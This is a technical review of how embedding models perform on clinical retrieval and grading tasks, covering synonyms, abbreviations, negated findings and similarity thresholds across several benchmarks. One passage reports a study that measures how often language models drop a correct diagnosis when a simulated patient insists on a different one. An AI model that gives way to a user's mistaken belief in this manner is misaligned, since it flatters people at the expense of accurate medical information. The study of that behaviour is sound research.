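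Much of that gap arose because the public models had learned mainly from English and had no second model to reorder their results. Rey-Blanco and Cruz also work for the company that makes the system. Still, the biomedical model's poor result suggests that medical training in one language may be of little use in another. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) reports that even advanced general models underperform on a new Chinese medical benchmark, which includes a synonym test.

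Pretraining on medical text may also help with concepts that have no labelled examples. *SNO-PI* (2026) compared several models as the final step of a system that links terms to SNOMED CT. Under the same training recipe, the model pretrained on biomedical articles was right for 78.4% of terms whose concepts were absent from the training notes, compared with 76.3% to 77.8% for the others. It led the runner-up by only 0.6 points, and all of these models chose among candidates instead of computing embeddings.

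Some recent projects still compare models whose training differs in more than subject matter. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* chose a general model, GTE-Qwen2, because it found the right passage for nine of ten questions, compared with four for BioBERT. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison, and BioBERT was not trained for search.

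The newest benchmark, *MedHEB* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 107 medical search tasks, but it adds little on text because only seven match text with text. Most of the others involve scans or photographs. *MedHEB* found that models strong at matching text with text, or images with text, were less reliable at other tasks, such as matching two kinds of scan. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained their own model on the benchmark's training data, so that model's results are open to the same question as MedTE's.

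### Testing on local documents

Public leaderboards are a poor substitute for a test on a hospital's own records. In the experiment by Myers and colleagues, BGE beat two models that had scored higher at search on MTEB, a widely used leaderboard for general embedding models. Results also differed between the experiment's two hospital collections. One embedding model built on Llama 3 did significantly better than Llama 3 itself on MIMIC-III but significantly worse on the Wisconsin records.

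Mikkelsen recommends that hospitals test candidate models on a sample of their own documents, with both keywords and sentences as queries, and always include keyword search. He suggests BGE, GTE or Nomic as a reasonable starting point. He also advises checking the similarity of random pairs, since models that averaged above 0.85 consistently retrieved poorly in his experiments. This check takes minutes and needs no labelled data, but a low average does not show that a model retrieves well.

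The sample should include both long and short documents. OpenAI's small embedding model scored 0.515 on the shortest third of case reports and 0.282 on the longest third, while MedCPT did about equally well on both.

A hospital can use a local test to reject a bad model more easily than to choose between good ones. With 500 keyword queries on dictated notes, Nomic's score of 0.768 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.734 to 0.800. ClinicalBERT's 0.129 is far outside that range, but BGE's 0.759 is well within it. Taking the queries from the hospital's own search logs would avoid the main weakness of Mikkelsen's design, though clinicians would then have to judge which documents answer each query.

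## Finding synonyms, abbreviations and implied diagnoses in patient records

The search scores so far do not distinguish passages that repeat the query's words from those that express the same thing differently. In *CliniQ*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a public test from 1,000 discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They sorted the relevant passages by how each matched the query and scored each type of match separately.

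### Five kinds of match

The summaries come from MIMIC-III. Zhao and colleagues cut them into 16,550 passages of 100 words, each overlapping the next by ten words. They created the queries by simplifying the names of the diagnosis codes, procedure codes and prescriptions attached to the 1,000 hospital stays. This gave 1,246 queries: 329 diseases, 365 procedures and 552 drugs.

A program first marked every passage that contained a query's exact words. GPT-4o then compared each passage with the remaining queries from that patient's codes, identified the relevant ones, and assigned each to one of four other types. This produced 77,206 relevant query-passage pairs.

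| Type of match | Query | Words in the record | Share of relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | ceftriaxone | ceftriaxone | 38% |
| Synonym | hypertension | high blood pressure | 32% |
| Abbreviation | rheumatoid arthritis | RA | 4% |
| Narrower term | acute renal failure | acute tubular necrosis | 6% |
| Implication | hypertension | amlodipine | 21% |

GPT-4o's instructions limited implied diagnoses to those that the record makes almost certain. Zhao and colleagues give amlodipine as an example, but it doesn't meet that standard because doctors also prescribe it for angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries).

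### From exact words to implied diagnoses

To compare the five types of match, Zhao and colleagues had each model rank the passages of one summary at a time, about 17 on average. When scoring one type, they removed the passages that matched in other ways. The score, out of 100, is the average of mean reciprocal rank, mean average precision and normalised discounted cumulative gain. The last of these gives credit for every relevant passage, but less the lower it ranks.

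| Method | Exact | Synonym | Abbreviation | Narrower | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 83.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 45.5 | 39.6 |
| Keyword search with UMLS terms added | 83.8 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 53.3 | 40.9 |
| BGE, 110 million parameters | 86.8 | 71.6 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| NV-Embed-v2, 7 billion parameters | 87.3 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 60.0 |

These scores are not percentages of correct answers. If one of 16 passages is relevant, a random order scores about 27 on average, and more if several are. Keyword search's 39.6 on implied diagnoses may therefore be little better than chance.

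NV-Embed-v2, a general model from Nvidia, did almost as well on synonyms as on exact words, while the much smaller BGE scored 15 points lower on synonyms than on exact words. NV-Embed-v2 led BGE by the most on abbreviations, at 15 points, and the two were almost level on exact words. Even NV-Embed-v2 did much worse on implied diagnoses, which require knowing, for example, what a drug treats.

Adding synonyms and narrower terms from the UMLS to the query raised keyword search scores by 7 to 8 points on those two types. It barely helped with abbreviations, and keyword search still trailed NV-Embed-v2 by about 30 points on synonyms.

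The abbreviation scores in CliniQ measure only whether a search for a full name finds its abbreviation. CliniQ has no separate score for the opposite error, in which a search for rheumatoid arthritis returns notes where "RA" means the right atrium.

### Why embedding search misses exact words

Both embedding models scored only about 87 when the passage contained the exact text of the query, which should be the easiest kind of match to find. Keyword search scored even lower, perhaps because long queries contain common words that also appear in irrelevant passages.

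*DR.EHR* (Zhao, Ying and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, describes a typical failure. One passage records that a patient received "Vanc, Ceftriaxone, Flagyl", along with fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. BGE ranked this passage 12th for the query "ceftriaxone". The word alone has a similarity of 1 to the query, but the search compares the query with the embedding of the whole passage, in which ceftriaxone is one detail among many.

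A simplified calculation shows how much a long list can dilute one name. Suppose a passage lists 20 drugs whose embeddings all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and the passage's embedding is their average. Its similarity to each drug is then

1/√20 = 0.22

A passage about a single related antibiotic, with a similarity of 0.6 to ceftriaxone, would rank higher without mentioning ceftriaxone. Real models do more than take an average, but they also have to fit every detail into one list of numbers. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) therefore describes the weakness as intrinsic to embedding search. Keyword search avoids it because its index records which passages contain each word.

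Length can't be the only cause, because the same failure occurs with very short texts. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested 404 queries on 3,024 Chinese image captions averaging 31 tokens. For the query "shoe", a caption about a box with a "do not step" symbol ranked above captions that mentioned shoes. Keyword search beat BGE on 40% of queries that named a single thing and lost on 28%, but it won on only 7% of queries with complex conditions and lost on 73%.

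The paper attributes part of the problem to training data, in which most queries concern a text's main subject and not its details. Further training on keywords raised BGE's score on the captions from 78.9 to 87.2. But it lowered the score on a set of video titles from 69.9 to 63.8, because the model now gave too much weight to minor words such as "Season 2".

### Drug names across 1,000 patients

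CliniQ's second test searches all 16,550 passages at once. The score is the average of three measures: mean reciprocal rank, the quality of the first ten results, and recall at 100 (the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results). Keyword search beat NV-Embed-v2 on drugs, 76.9 to 63.8, but was far behind on diseases (33.8 to 51.5) and procedures (33.6 to 54.1).

The main reason is that records usually give a drug's name exactly as it appears in the query. Nearly 70% of the relevant pairs for drugs are exact string matches, compared with less than 10% for diseases and procedures. Many passages also contain long medication lists, so there are thousands of similar passages that an embedding model can confuse.

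Keyword search led because it ranked the first relevant passage higher. Its mean reciprocal rank for drugs was 88.4, against 69.2 for NV-Embed-v2, but recall at 100 was almost the same, at 53.7% and 51.7%. When the search covered only one patient's summary, NV-Embed-v2 did better on drugs, scoring 86.0 against 72.1. A single summary may mention a drug only by a brand name or an abbreviation, which keyword search cannot find. Across 1,000 patients, at least one passage usually contains the exact name, and keyword search can rank it first.

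The labels also favoured keyword search in this test. The program looked for exact names in every passage, but GPT-4o looked for other kinds of match only among the patient's own codes. If a doctor wrote a drug's brand name but the drug wasn't on the patient's prescription list, the passage was labelled irrelevant, and a model that found it lost points.

Since the two methods fail on different passages, Zhao and colleagues also combined them through reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage gets the score

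1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂) + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are its ranks in the different searches. A passage ranked first by one search and 40th by another gets 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026. One ranked fifth by both gets 2/65, or 0.031, and so comes out ahead.

Combining keyword search, NV-Embed-v2 and an OpenAI embedding model raised the score for finding exact strings in a single summary to 94.3 and the score for finding drugs across all patients to 81.5. The combination scored about two points lower than NV-Embed-v2 alone on abbreviations and implied diagnoses, where keyword search mostly adds errors.

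The best balance between keyword and embedding search depends on the records and the embedding model. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) weights keyword ranks at 0.70 and ranks from a PubMedBERT embedding model at 0.30, because keyword search did better on its patients' records.

### Training a model on hospital notes

Zhao and colleagues trained the DR.EHR embedding models on 332,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital as MIMIC-III. The training uses the same type of loss formula as SapBERT's, but it compares a passage with the terms someone might use to search for it, rather than one name with another.

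In the first stage, the terms come mainly from BIOS, a knowledge graph (a database of terms and the relationships between them). The software finds the BIOS terms in each passage, and a small Llama model spells out the abbreviations. The software then adds synonyms, broader terms, and related terms such as the disease a drug may treat. It leaves out narrower terms, because a passage that mentions only arthritis does not show which type the patient has. Each passage has 138 matching terms on average.

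In the second stage, the Llama model reads each passage and writes about 16 names of diseases, procedures and drugs that the passage mentions or implies. A medical student checked 831 of these names and judged 85% valid, so roughly one in seven training examples is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model from BGE and a large one from NV-Embed-v2. To see what each kind of data contributed, they trained the small model on the second-stage data alone, then added the first-stage data one kind at a time. The table shows the small model's scores within single summaries.

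| Training data | Exact | Synonym | Abbreviation | Narrower | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BGE as released) | 86.8 | 71.6 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| Generated queries only | 97.3 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| + terms found in the passage | 97.6 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| + spelled-out abbreviations | 97.5 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| + synonyms | 97.7 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
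| + broader terms | 97.4 | 85.9 | 81.9 | 75.7 | 64.2 |
| + related terms (complete model) | 97.3 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 76.9 | 67.6 |

The complete small model beats NV-Embed-v2, which has more than 60 times as many parameters, on every type of match. The generated queries alone produced most of the gain, including 21 of the 26 points on abbreviations. Each kind of first-stage data mostly helped with the corresponding type of match. Synonyms raised the synonym score by 2.4 points, broader terms raised the score for narrower matches by 4.4, and related terms raised the score for implied diagnoses by 3.4. Zhao and colleagues give no scores for the first stage alone, so the knowledge graph might achieve more by itself than these small gains suggest.

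The score on exact strings rose from 86.8 to 97.3, even though the model is the same size as BGE and still represents each passage with 768 numbers. The earlier failures at exact matching in 100-word passages were therefore mostly a result of training, not a fixed limit on what one embedding can hold. Longer passages might still reach such a limit.

However, the training queries have to include the kind of term being searched for. In searches for drugs across all patients, the complete small model scored 86.0, well above keyword search. A version trained only on disease queries in its second stage scored 60.2, slightly below BGE's 62.1, and one trained only on drug queries in that stage scored 85.5.

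Keyword training had damaged BGE's performance on video titles, but DR.EHR shows little sign of a similar trade-off. It also did better than the models it started from on most of five sets of full questions about patients. This result is weak evidence, because most of the questions name something that appears word for word in the notes.

DR.EHR's good search results do not make it suitable for assigning codes. In two of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the small model gives "phenytoin" and "Dilantin", a brand name for the same drug, a similarity of 0.86. It gives the same score to "diabetes mellitus" and "metformin", a drug for diabetes. Both kinds of similarity help in a search, but these scores could not be used to identify which pair means the same thing, as coding requires.

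### Why recall at 100 cannot reach 100%

Across all patients, NV-Embed-v2 had a recall at 100 of 51.5%, the small DR.EHR model 64.1% and the large one 67.0%. The last figure seems to mean that the best model misses a third of the relevant passages, but some of those misses are unavoidable. If a query has 300 relevant passages, a perfect search can fit only 100 of them into the first 100 results, for a recall of 33%. If a second query has 20 relevant passages, the perfect search finds them all, and its average over the two queries is

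(33% + 100%)/2 = 67%

CliniQ almost certainly contains many queries with more than 100 relevant passages. Disease queries have 98 relevant passages on average and procedure queries have 25, which leaves an average of about 65 for drug queries. If no query had more than 100, nearly every disease would need close to 100 to produce an average of 98. That is implausible, because common conditions such as hypertension appear in far more records than tuberculosis does.

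Zhao and colleagues do not report the highest possible recall, so readers cannot tell how far 67.0% falls below it. This limit is the same for every model, so it does not explain the 15.5-point gain over NV-Embed-v2. It probably contributes to the large model's low recall on diseases, which was 49.9%, compared with 63.6% on procedures and 79.5% on drugs.

Recall at 100 also counts passages, but a researcher looking for patients to study may need only one good passage per patient. *CohortFlow* (2026), a system for finding such patients, combines keyword search with embeddings and applies any limit on results to each patient separately, so patients with many relevant passages can't crowd out the others.

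### How reliable are the labels?

Two senior medical students checked 5,221 of CliniQ's labels, from the records of ten patients, and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's relevance labels agreed with the students' final labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students' individual labels from before the discussion scored 0.989 and 0.992. Most of the errors, by both GPT-4o and the students, came from treating a weak link as an implication, so the scores for implied diagnoses are probably the least reliable.

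This check does not cover missing labels. Hospital codes are incomplete, and GPT-4o judged passages only for diseases in the patient's codes. The single-summary scores mostly avoid this problem because they use only queries from the patient's own codes. In the search across all patients, models that recognise synonyms well probably lose points for correct results that the codes left out.

A bigger concern is that DR.EHR's results may depend heavily on one hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV cover overlapping years at the same Boston hospital, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe checking for notes that appear in both the training and the test data. Even without shared notes, the model has learned that hospital's abbreviations and habits. The same group also designed the test, and trained the model using the test's passage length and three query types. CliniQ contains only discharge summaries,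 which may be tidier than the notes staff write during a hospital stay.

### Records from Essen and Stanford

An experiment in Germany suggests that training on hospital notes also helps outside Boston. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) took 400,000 documents from University Hospital Essen and used a language model to write questions about each passage. They then trained a multilingual version of the E5 embedding model on about 8.8 million question-passage pairs. On other patients from the same hospital, mean average precision over the first 100 results rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

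These scores are low partly because Arzideh and colleagues used questions that the language model had written for more than one passage, and counted only those passages as correct. Other passages with a good answer probably counted as errors. The better search had little effect on the final answers. When a language model answered questions from one patient's records, its answers scored 0.781 for similarity to the reference answers with the new embeddings and 0.778 with the old ones.

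The most demanding recent test, *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), uses the whole histories of 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting each patient, and 508 remained after physicians checked them. Nine language models answered from the most recent notes, from passages found by keyword search or embeddings, or by searching the record themselves. A model's score was the share of facts in the reference answer that its own answer included.

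Embedding search consistently beat keyword search here, whereas in CliniQ keyword search did better for drug names. Compared with giving GPT-5.4 Nano the most recent notes, for example, embedding search raised the share of facts by 0.03 and keyword search lowered it by 0.07. This contrast with CliniQ is consistent with the caption experiment, in which keyword search did well on single names and poorly on complex queries.

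The best combination of model and method, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most recent notes, included only 78% of the facts. Some facts counted as missing because the reference answer reflected only one interpretation of the question. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted other valid interpretations of a sample of questions, the share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points on average. Omissions remained, though, and were more common when the answer was spread over several hospital visits. With embedding search, the share of facts found was 13 percentage points lower for those questions than for questions a single source could answer.

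## Telling similar diseases and negated findings apart

An embedding model can give nearly the same embedding to two texts with different clinical meanings. While missing a synonym leaves information out of a search, this error can add false information, such as a disease the patient doesn't have or a finding the doctor ruled out. The most similarly spelled pairs in the 2020 test were designed to provoke it. Newer studies measure it on ordinary diagnosis names and on sentences that differ by one "no", often because researchers wanted to use embeddings to grade a language model's answers.

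### Seventeen pairs of diagnosis names

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models give up a diagnosis when a simulated patient insists on a different one. Counting these cases required deciding whether two names refer to the same disease. If the patient says "myocardial infarction" and the model answers "heart attack", the model has adopted the patient's belief. But if the patient says "carpal tunnel syndrome" (a trapped nerve at the wrist) and the model answers "cubital tunnel syndrome" (a trapped nerve at the elbow), it has not, because these are different diseases with similar names.

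They compared five ways of computing embeddings on 17 pairs of names: five rephrasings of one diagnosis, four everyday synonyms, six pairs of related but different diseases, and two unrelated pairs. The table gives the cosine distance for 12 of the pairs. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so smaller numbers mean more similar embeddings. SapBERT appears twice because they tried both the output at the opening marker and the average over all tokens. BioClinical ModernBERT is a newer medical version of BERT.

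| Pair | CODER | SapBERT, average | SapBERT, marker | BioClinical ModernBERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rephrasing** | | | | | |
| Acute kidney injury / the same, with its cause | 0.203 | 0.254 | 0.322 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| **Everyday synonyms** | | | | | |
| Myocardial infarction / heart attack | 0.148 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.364 | 0.400 |
| Cerebrovascular accident / stroke | 0.113 | 0.210 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.403 |
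| Hypertension / high blood pressure | 0.062 | 0.176 | 0.105 | 0.346 | 0.228 |
| Influenza / flu | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.508 | 0.553 |
| **Related but different** | | | | | |
| Carpal / cubital tunnel syndrome | 0.115 | 0.203 | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.193 |
| Allergic / vasomotor rhinitis | 0.102 | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.255 | 0.210 |
| Type 2 / type 1 diabetes mellitus | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.204 | 0.101 | 0.258 |
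| Acute kidney injury / chronic kidney disease | 0.261 | 0.467 | 0.526 | 0.425 | 0.381 |
| Pneumonia / bronchitis | 0.192 | 0.313 | 0.421 | 0.372 | 0.475 |
| Hypertension / hypotension | 0.190 | 0.305 | 0.537 | 0.375 | 0.524 |
| **Unrelated** | | | | | |
| Allergic rhinitis / acute kidney injury | 0.365 | 0.570 | 0.699 | 0.881 | 0.800 |

Manoranjan and colleagues then compared each of the four synonym pairs with each of the six pairs of related but different diseases, making 24 comparisons. A comparison is correct if the synonyms are closer together. In CODER, for example, "cerebrovascular accident" and "stroke" are 0.113 apart. That is closer than five of the six different-disease pairs, but allergic and vasomotor rhinitis (a runny nose without an allergy) are closer still, at 0.102. CODER therefore gets five of this synonym pair's six comparisons right.

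CODER got 21 of the 24 right, and SapBERT got 21 with the marker and 22 with the average. BioBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT each got 8, fewer than the 12 that random distances would give on average. Only the three better configurations were trained on UMLS synonyms, so this training clearly helps. But none of the five fully separated synonyms from related diseases. In every column, carpal and cubital tunnel syndrome are closer together than "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack".

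Manoranjan and colleagues chose CODER because it was the only configuration that put all four synonym pairs below a distance of 0.15. This is a weak reason, because CODER's distances are generally small. It puts even the unrelated pair only 0.365 apart, compared with 0.800 for BioBERT. With a threshold of 0.26, the averaged SapBERT would accept all nine rephrasings and synonyms and only one pair of different diseases. CODER, with a threshold of 0.15, accepts eight of the nine and two pairs of different diseases. But Manoranjan and colleagues note that 17 handmade pairs are too few to rank the three configurations trained on synonyms.

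### Where to set the threshold

Any program that uses embedding distance to decide whether two names match needs a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the program matches fewer names of different diseases but also rejects more real synonyms.

The next table applies five thresholds to CODER's distances. The last column shows how each threshold would affect the grading of a hypothetical language model that diagnoses 100 patients. In this example, the model gives the right diagnosis in different words 60 times and names a related but wrong disease 40 times. We assume the program accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as the corresponding pairs in the table.

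| Threshold | Same disease, accepted (of 9) | Different disease, accepted (of 6) | Reported accuracy (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.12 | 7 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 8 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.21 | 9 | 5 | 93% |

At a threshold of 0.15, for instance, the program accepts 8/9 of the 60 right answers (about 53) and 2/6 of the 40 wrong ones (about 13), for a reported accuracy of 67%. Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.21 nearly triples the reported accuracy, even though the model's answers stay the same.

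At a threshold of 0.12, the reported accuracy is correct only because the program rejects 13 right answers and accepts 13 wrong ones. If a second model also got 60 cases right but its 40 errors were unrelated diseases, the program would reject all 40 errors along with 13 right answers, and report 47% accuracy. Two equally accurate models would then appear 13 points apart.

Manoranjan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing CODER embeddings only when their software could not link both names to UMLS concepts. On questions from medical licensing exams, UMLS links were enough for 81% to 92% of the comparisons between first and last diagnoses for eight of the nine models tested, and 71% for the ninth. They were enough for only 31% to 80% on published case reports, whose diagnoses are longer and more specific.

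They also repeated the analysis without 104 cases in which this procedure treated the patient's wrong belief as the correct answer. No model's results for the beliefs closest to the truth changed by more than 0.7 points, so these confusions seem to have had little effect on the main findings. Comparing the unlinked names as plain text instead of using embeddings would have been worse, because it would have counted rewordings as new diagnoses and raised one model's rate of changed diagnoses on the case reports by 22.2 points.

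A distance above the threshold is also a poor measure of how serious a mistake is. Manoranjan and colleagues planned to use CODER distance to grade how wrong each patient's belief was, but dropped the plan because the distance between two diseases barely correlated with how similar their symptoms were (Spearman correlations of 0.05 and 0.08 on the two sets of cases).

### Partial credit for the wrong organ

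Some evaluations avoid a threshold by using the similarity itself as the score. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on filling in forms from pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. For free-text fields such as the type of disease, they scored each model by the average cosine similarity between its answers and the reference answers.

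To choose an embedding model for the scoring, they compared two general-purpose models, MiniLM and MPNet, with a medically trained version of Google's EmbeddingGemma. The table shows cosine similarities, so higher numbers now mean more similar embeddings.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
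| Arm | Upper extremity | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Renal cell carcinoma | RCC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Resection | Resectie (Dutch) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Moderate | Střední (Czech) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Bladder | Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Suspicion of tumour | Metastasis | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| No evidence of tumour | Evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes | No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

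Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model because it was much better at matching synonyms, abbreviations and translations, which they needed for their reports. But it also gave "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck" a similarity of 0.77, higher than the score it gave "renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation. The general models scored the same two body parts at 0.19 and 0.23. The medical model seems to raise the similarity between medical terms whether or not they match.

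High similarities for wrong answers make the final scores hard to interpret. For type of disease in the English reports on soft-tissue tumours, the best language model scored 0.90. If every right answer scored 1 and every wrong one 0.75, a score of 0.90 would mean that only 60% of the answers were right:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90

If wrong answers scored 0.20 instead, the same 0.90 would mean that 87.5% of answers were correct. The true share is unknown, partly because correct answers that are worded differently also score below 1.

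The comparison with people is more reliable than the score itself. Spaanderman and colleagues scored human annotators' answers against each other in the same way and got 0.89, so any inflation affects both figures. But when right and wrong answers get similar scores, real differences between models, or between models and people, look small.

The two negated pairs are the most worrying. The medical model scored them 0.96 and 0.97, higher than most of the true matches, so a language model that reported a tumour where the pathologist found none would get a nearly perfect score. Spaanderman and colleagues advise against using embeddings for such answers and recommend fields with fixed options, such as "present" and "absent", which software can compare exactly.

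### Why one "no" changes so little

A simplified calculation shows why negation has so little effect. Suppose every word has an embedding of length 1, all of them at right angles to each other, and a text's embedding is their average. Adding "no" to a text of n different words then gives a similarity between the old and new texts of

√(n/(n + 1))

Adding "no" to the three-word phrase "evidence of tumour" gives an embedding with a similarity of 0.87 to the original. The similarity is 0.98 for a 20-word sentence and 0.998 for a 200-word report. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" in the 20-word sentence leaves 18 of the 20 words unchanged and gives a similarity of 0.90. The harmless rewording therefore changes the embedding more than adding "no", which reverses the meaning.

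Contextual models can handle negation better, since "no" can change the vector for every other word in the text. Whether it does depends on training, which gives the models little reason to learn the difference between "effusion" and "no effusion" because, like other opposites, they appear in similar contexts. In contrastive training, a passage that rules out a disease can be a good match for a question about that disease, and a randomly chosen non-match is seldom the matching sentence with a "no" added.

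General-purpose models also handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most of them failed a simple test that compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with its negation. It also describes earlier work in which BERT and two similar models still had trouble with negation after further training on examples that contained it.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) shows the problem negation causes when embeddings are used to grade answers. It used a large GTE model to compare a language model's conclusion, the reference answer and a negated version of the reference answer. The conclusion was closest to the reference answer, but the negated version came second.

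### Negated findings in radiology

Radiology reports are full of negation because radiologists list what they looked for and did not find. A search for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can therefore return many reports that say "no pneumothorax".

Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), who work for the imaging company Qure.ai, measured how often a search for a finding returns reports that say it is absent. In *QureRadEmbed*, they ran 17 short queries on a public collection of chest X-ray reports. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, 17.1% of the top ten results stated that the finding was absent. After they trained the model further on radiology reports, none of the top ten results did.

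For this training, a language model listed the findings in each report, along with details such as size, side and severity. Fixed rules then set a target similarity for two reports, and lowered it if one report stated a finding that the other ruled out. Not mentioning a finding did not count as ruling it out. The result is encouraging, but the test used only 17 queries and doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

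The same weakness appears in models that place images and text in one embedding space so that a written query can find matching scans. *NAST* (2026) tested such medical models on multiple-choice questions whose affirmative and negated versions had the same sentence structure. Every model did worse on the negated versions.

*Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) tested one such model, CheXagent, on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). When a query said there was no effusion, the model often returned X-rays that showed one. Training its text side on pairs of opposites, each with a matching image, raised accuracy on negated and mixed queries by nearly 15% but slightly lowered it on affirmative queries. The test used only 70 images and one condition, so it is unclear whether the gain would extend to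 other findings.

### Similarity ratings written by language models

A language model can also read two reports and rate their similarity without comparing embeddings. In principle it can take account of a "no" directly, but Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025), in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, found that a "no" had little effect on small models' ratings. They asked four models to rate pairs of reports out of 10, first with identical reports and then with reports in which one finding had been negated using another prompt, such as "no back muscle spasm" for "back muscle spasm".

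| Model | Identical reports | One finding negated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| BioMistral | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

Two of the models rated identical reports at about 8, so their ratings were unreliable even without negation. The test may also understate the problem. Llama 3.1 wrote the altered reports, and two of the paper's three examples reverse two findings instead of one. All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2023 and 2024, so these ratings are a poor guide to what current models can do.

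### Checking for negation after the match

One remedy is to use embeddings only to find the statements to compare, and to use rules to make the decision. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks summaries of hospital stays this way. It splits the summary and the patient's record into single claims, then matches each summary claim to the record claim with the most similar embedding. The rules are then applied to the matched claims without using the similarity score.

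Six rules test the claims for errors such as different numbers, events in the wrong order or opposite negation. The negation rule detects words such as "no", "denies", "without" and "ruled out". If the summary contains "no evidence of pneumonia" and the record contains "treated for pneumonia", the claims concern the same disease but only one is negated, so the system marks the summary's claim as unsupported.

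The system checked 3,786 claims from 104 summaries against the record. Of the claims it marked as supported, 89% were, and it correctly identified 82% of all supported claims. It caught only 69% of the unsupported claims and marked the other 288 as supported. The reported figures imply that 502 of the 1,158 claims it flagged as unsupported, or 43%, were actually supported.

Zeba and colleagues report that without the negation rule, the first figure fell from 89% to 80% and the second from 82% to 71%. The second drop is hard to explain. A claim must pass every rule to count as supported, so removing a rule should never cause the system to reject more claims. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much the negation rule contributes.

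Such rules also miss negatives that contain none of the listed negation words, such as "afebrile" (without fever). They compare only the claims that the embeddings have paired, so a wrong pairing can produce a wrong verdict.

### Comparing one finding at a time

Another remedy is to compare reports finding by finding, so that a single reversed finding counts for more. Pearson and colleagues used software to list the medical terms in a trainee's report and in the senior radiologist's final version. Llama 3.1 then judged whether each shared term had the same context in both, which should reveal a negated finding. The score is

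matched / (matched + 1.5 × mismatched + 2 × missing + surplus)

where "missing" terms appear only in the final report and "surplus" terms only in the trainee's. If eight terms match and one is negated, the score is 8/(8 + 1.5) = 0.84, a much larger drop than one "no" causes in the embedding of a whole report.

This score matched the radiologists' rating, rounded to the nearest whole number, on 67% of 115 pairs of reports. Llama 3.1's own ratings matched on 43%, and a simple count of shared words matched on 57%. Pearson and colleagues chose the score's weights partly by how well the results fitted the radiologists' ratings, so the 67% may be too high.

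Prabhu and colleagues compared whole reports with individual sentences more directly. They introduced one error into a report, such as changing left to right, and had a language model write a harmless paraphrase of the original. The table shows how often the report with the error scored lower than the paraphrase, as it should. Guessing would give 50%. The last method, GREEN, is a language model that reads both reports and lists the clinically significant errors.

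| Method | All errors, X-ray | All errors, CT | Wrong side, X-ray | Wrong side, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per report | 53.7% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| Sentence by sentence | 61.8% | 71.7% | 45.2% | 63.0% |
| GREEN | 74.3% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 77.8% |

With one embedding per report, a report naming the wrong side of the body scored higher than a correct paraphrase more than 90% of the time. As in the simplified calculation, rewording changed the embedding more than the one decisive word did. The model had been trained specifically on differences of side and handled them almost perfectly in short phrases, so much of the problem must come from compressing a whole report into one embedding.

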